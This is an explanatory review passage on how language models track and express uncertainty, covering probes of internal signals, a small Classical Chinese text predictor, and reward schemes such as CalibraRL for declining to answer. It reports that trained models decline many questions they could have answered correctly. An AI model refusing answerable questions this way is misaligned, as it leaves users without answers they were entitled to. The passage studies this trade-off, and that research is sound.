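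The rescue fits the hypothesis that the model had a signal it failed to express, because the trained output was no better than the best probe had been before training. However, Cacioli chose the change after the first failure and tested it in one run of one model, so the result needs replication. Cacioli also raises the possibility that the model learned which kinds of question it gets wrong. The model had answered 85% of the training questions correctly either every time or never.

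The training targets came from an answer key, although the paper describes the training as passing on the model's own consistency. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5% despite its perfect consistency. So the training supplied information about confident errors that the model could not have obtained by sampling its own answers.

Transfer to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was weak, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.616. The two AUROCs are hard to compare because the answer format changed and accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, even though the training taught no exam material. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by about 7.5 percentage points both with and without the filter, so training on wrong answers probably wasn't the main cause of the drop.

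### A model that never learned to express doubt

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* studied a language model that was trained only to predict text, not to answer questions or admit ignorance. The model had 318 million parameters and was trained on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. The study tested it on 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 that combined a real event with a fictional detail. In one of the combined descriptions, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying.

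The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. A perplexity of 31 is like choosing among 31 equally likely options for each token. Average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for mixed ones. In a smaller set of three prompts per group, the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50 during training.

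Over the same period, the model did not express uncertainty more often. It used phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its responses to familiar ones. The researchers attribute the higher figure to court officials in the training texts, who politely claim not to know before answering confidently.

The perplexity result is evidence that the model had learned which people and events go together, but not that it had a signal of its own ignorance. Perplexity measures how surprising the prompt is, and a story about a flying poet is surprising whether or not the model can answer a question about him. A prompt such as "In what year was Henrik Vaalund born?" might be unsurprising even though the model doesn't know the answer. Perplexity is also calculated from the model's output probabilities, not its hidden states.

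The paper repeats its tests on seven English and Japanese models with 110 million to 1.56 billion parameters. Five of the seven had lower perplexity on real events than on invented ones, and none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. But the tests of expressed doubt were small, with 30 questions in English and 10 in Japanese, and they counted only fixed phrases as doubt.

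These results support the claim that small text predictors don't spontaneously express doubt when they should. A text predictor imitates what people write, and people seldom write about events just to say they know nothing about them. The results don't establish the researchers' more general claim that models learn to admit ignorance only through explicit training, because GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than the largest of these models, needed only 50 examples in its prompt to state fairly calibrated confidence about arithmetic. A model may therefore fail to express doubt spontaneously even when it could do so if shown how.

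### Rewarding refusals

By late 2026, some reinforcement-learning methods vary the reward for declining to answer from question to question. In *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each question several times, and the reward for "I don't know" depends on how many of its other attempts were right. If one of six attempts was right, the method estimates a 94% chance that the model's true accuracy on the question is below one half, and declining earns about +0.44. If five of the six were right, declining earns about −0.44. The method also penalizes wrong answers more when the model gave their tokens high probability.

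The researchers tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and gave them five Wikipedia passages with each question. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, calculated from the paper's scores. R-Tuning trains the model on examples of refusals, while TruthRL gives it fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
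|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| Reward for right answers only | 49% | 50% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 22% | 14% | 64% |
| TruthRL | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| CalibraRL | 27% | 12% | 61% |

Compared with prompting alone, CalibraRL cut wrong answers by two-thirds and kept the share of right answers about the same. A model rewarded only for right answers got 49% right by always answering. If the CalibraRL model could have done the same, it would have been right on about 37% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered, so its refusals were selective but also withheld many right answers.

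This selectivity partly carried over to other datasets. On Natural Questions, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was −9.1 percentage points for the prompted model, 9.7 after training on TriviaQA, and 14.4 after training on Natural Questions itself. Declining more questions at random could bring a negative score closer to zero but not above it. On HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions, the score rose only from −11.6 to −1.4, which more frequent refusals alone could explain. Because the passages came with the questions, some refusals may also reflect a missing passage rather than a gap in what the model had learned.

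#### Whether the signal survives training

Zhang and colleagues also report that their training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities by 30.8% on average. ECE can fall without the model becoming less confident in its errors. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 69%, while its ECE fell from 0.318 to 0.193. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average token probability on those answers rose from about 75% to 88%. Calibration would then have improved because the model declined more of the questions it would have got wrong.

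Researchers can test what such training does to an internal signal by fitting one probe before training and another afterwards, then trying both on the trained model. They need to label the questions again, because training may change which ones the model can answer. If the old probe still works, the signal has kept its form. If only the new probe works, the signal has moved or training has created another one. If neither works, the signal may be gone, or the probes may have missed it.

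The limited evidence suggests that a signal can survive such training. On competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues' probe worked at least as well on the version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence as on the original. In Guo and colleagues' model that wrote markers of uncertainty, a probe at the first marker still predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.74. All the responses in that test contained a marker, and 77% of them were wrong, so the probe was detecting differences in reliability that the marker alone did not express.
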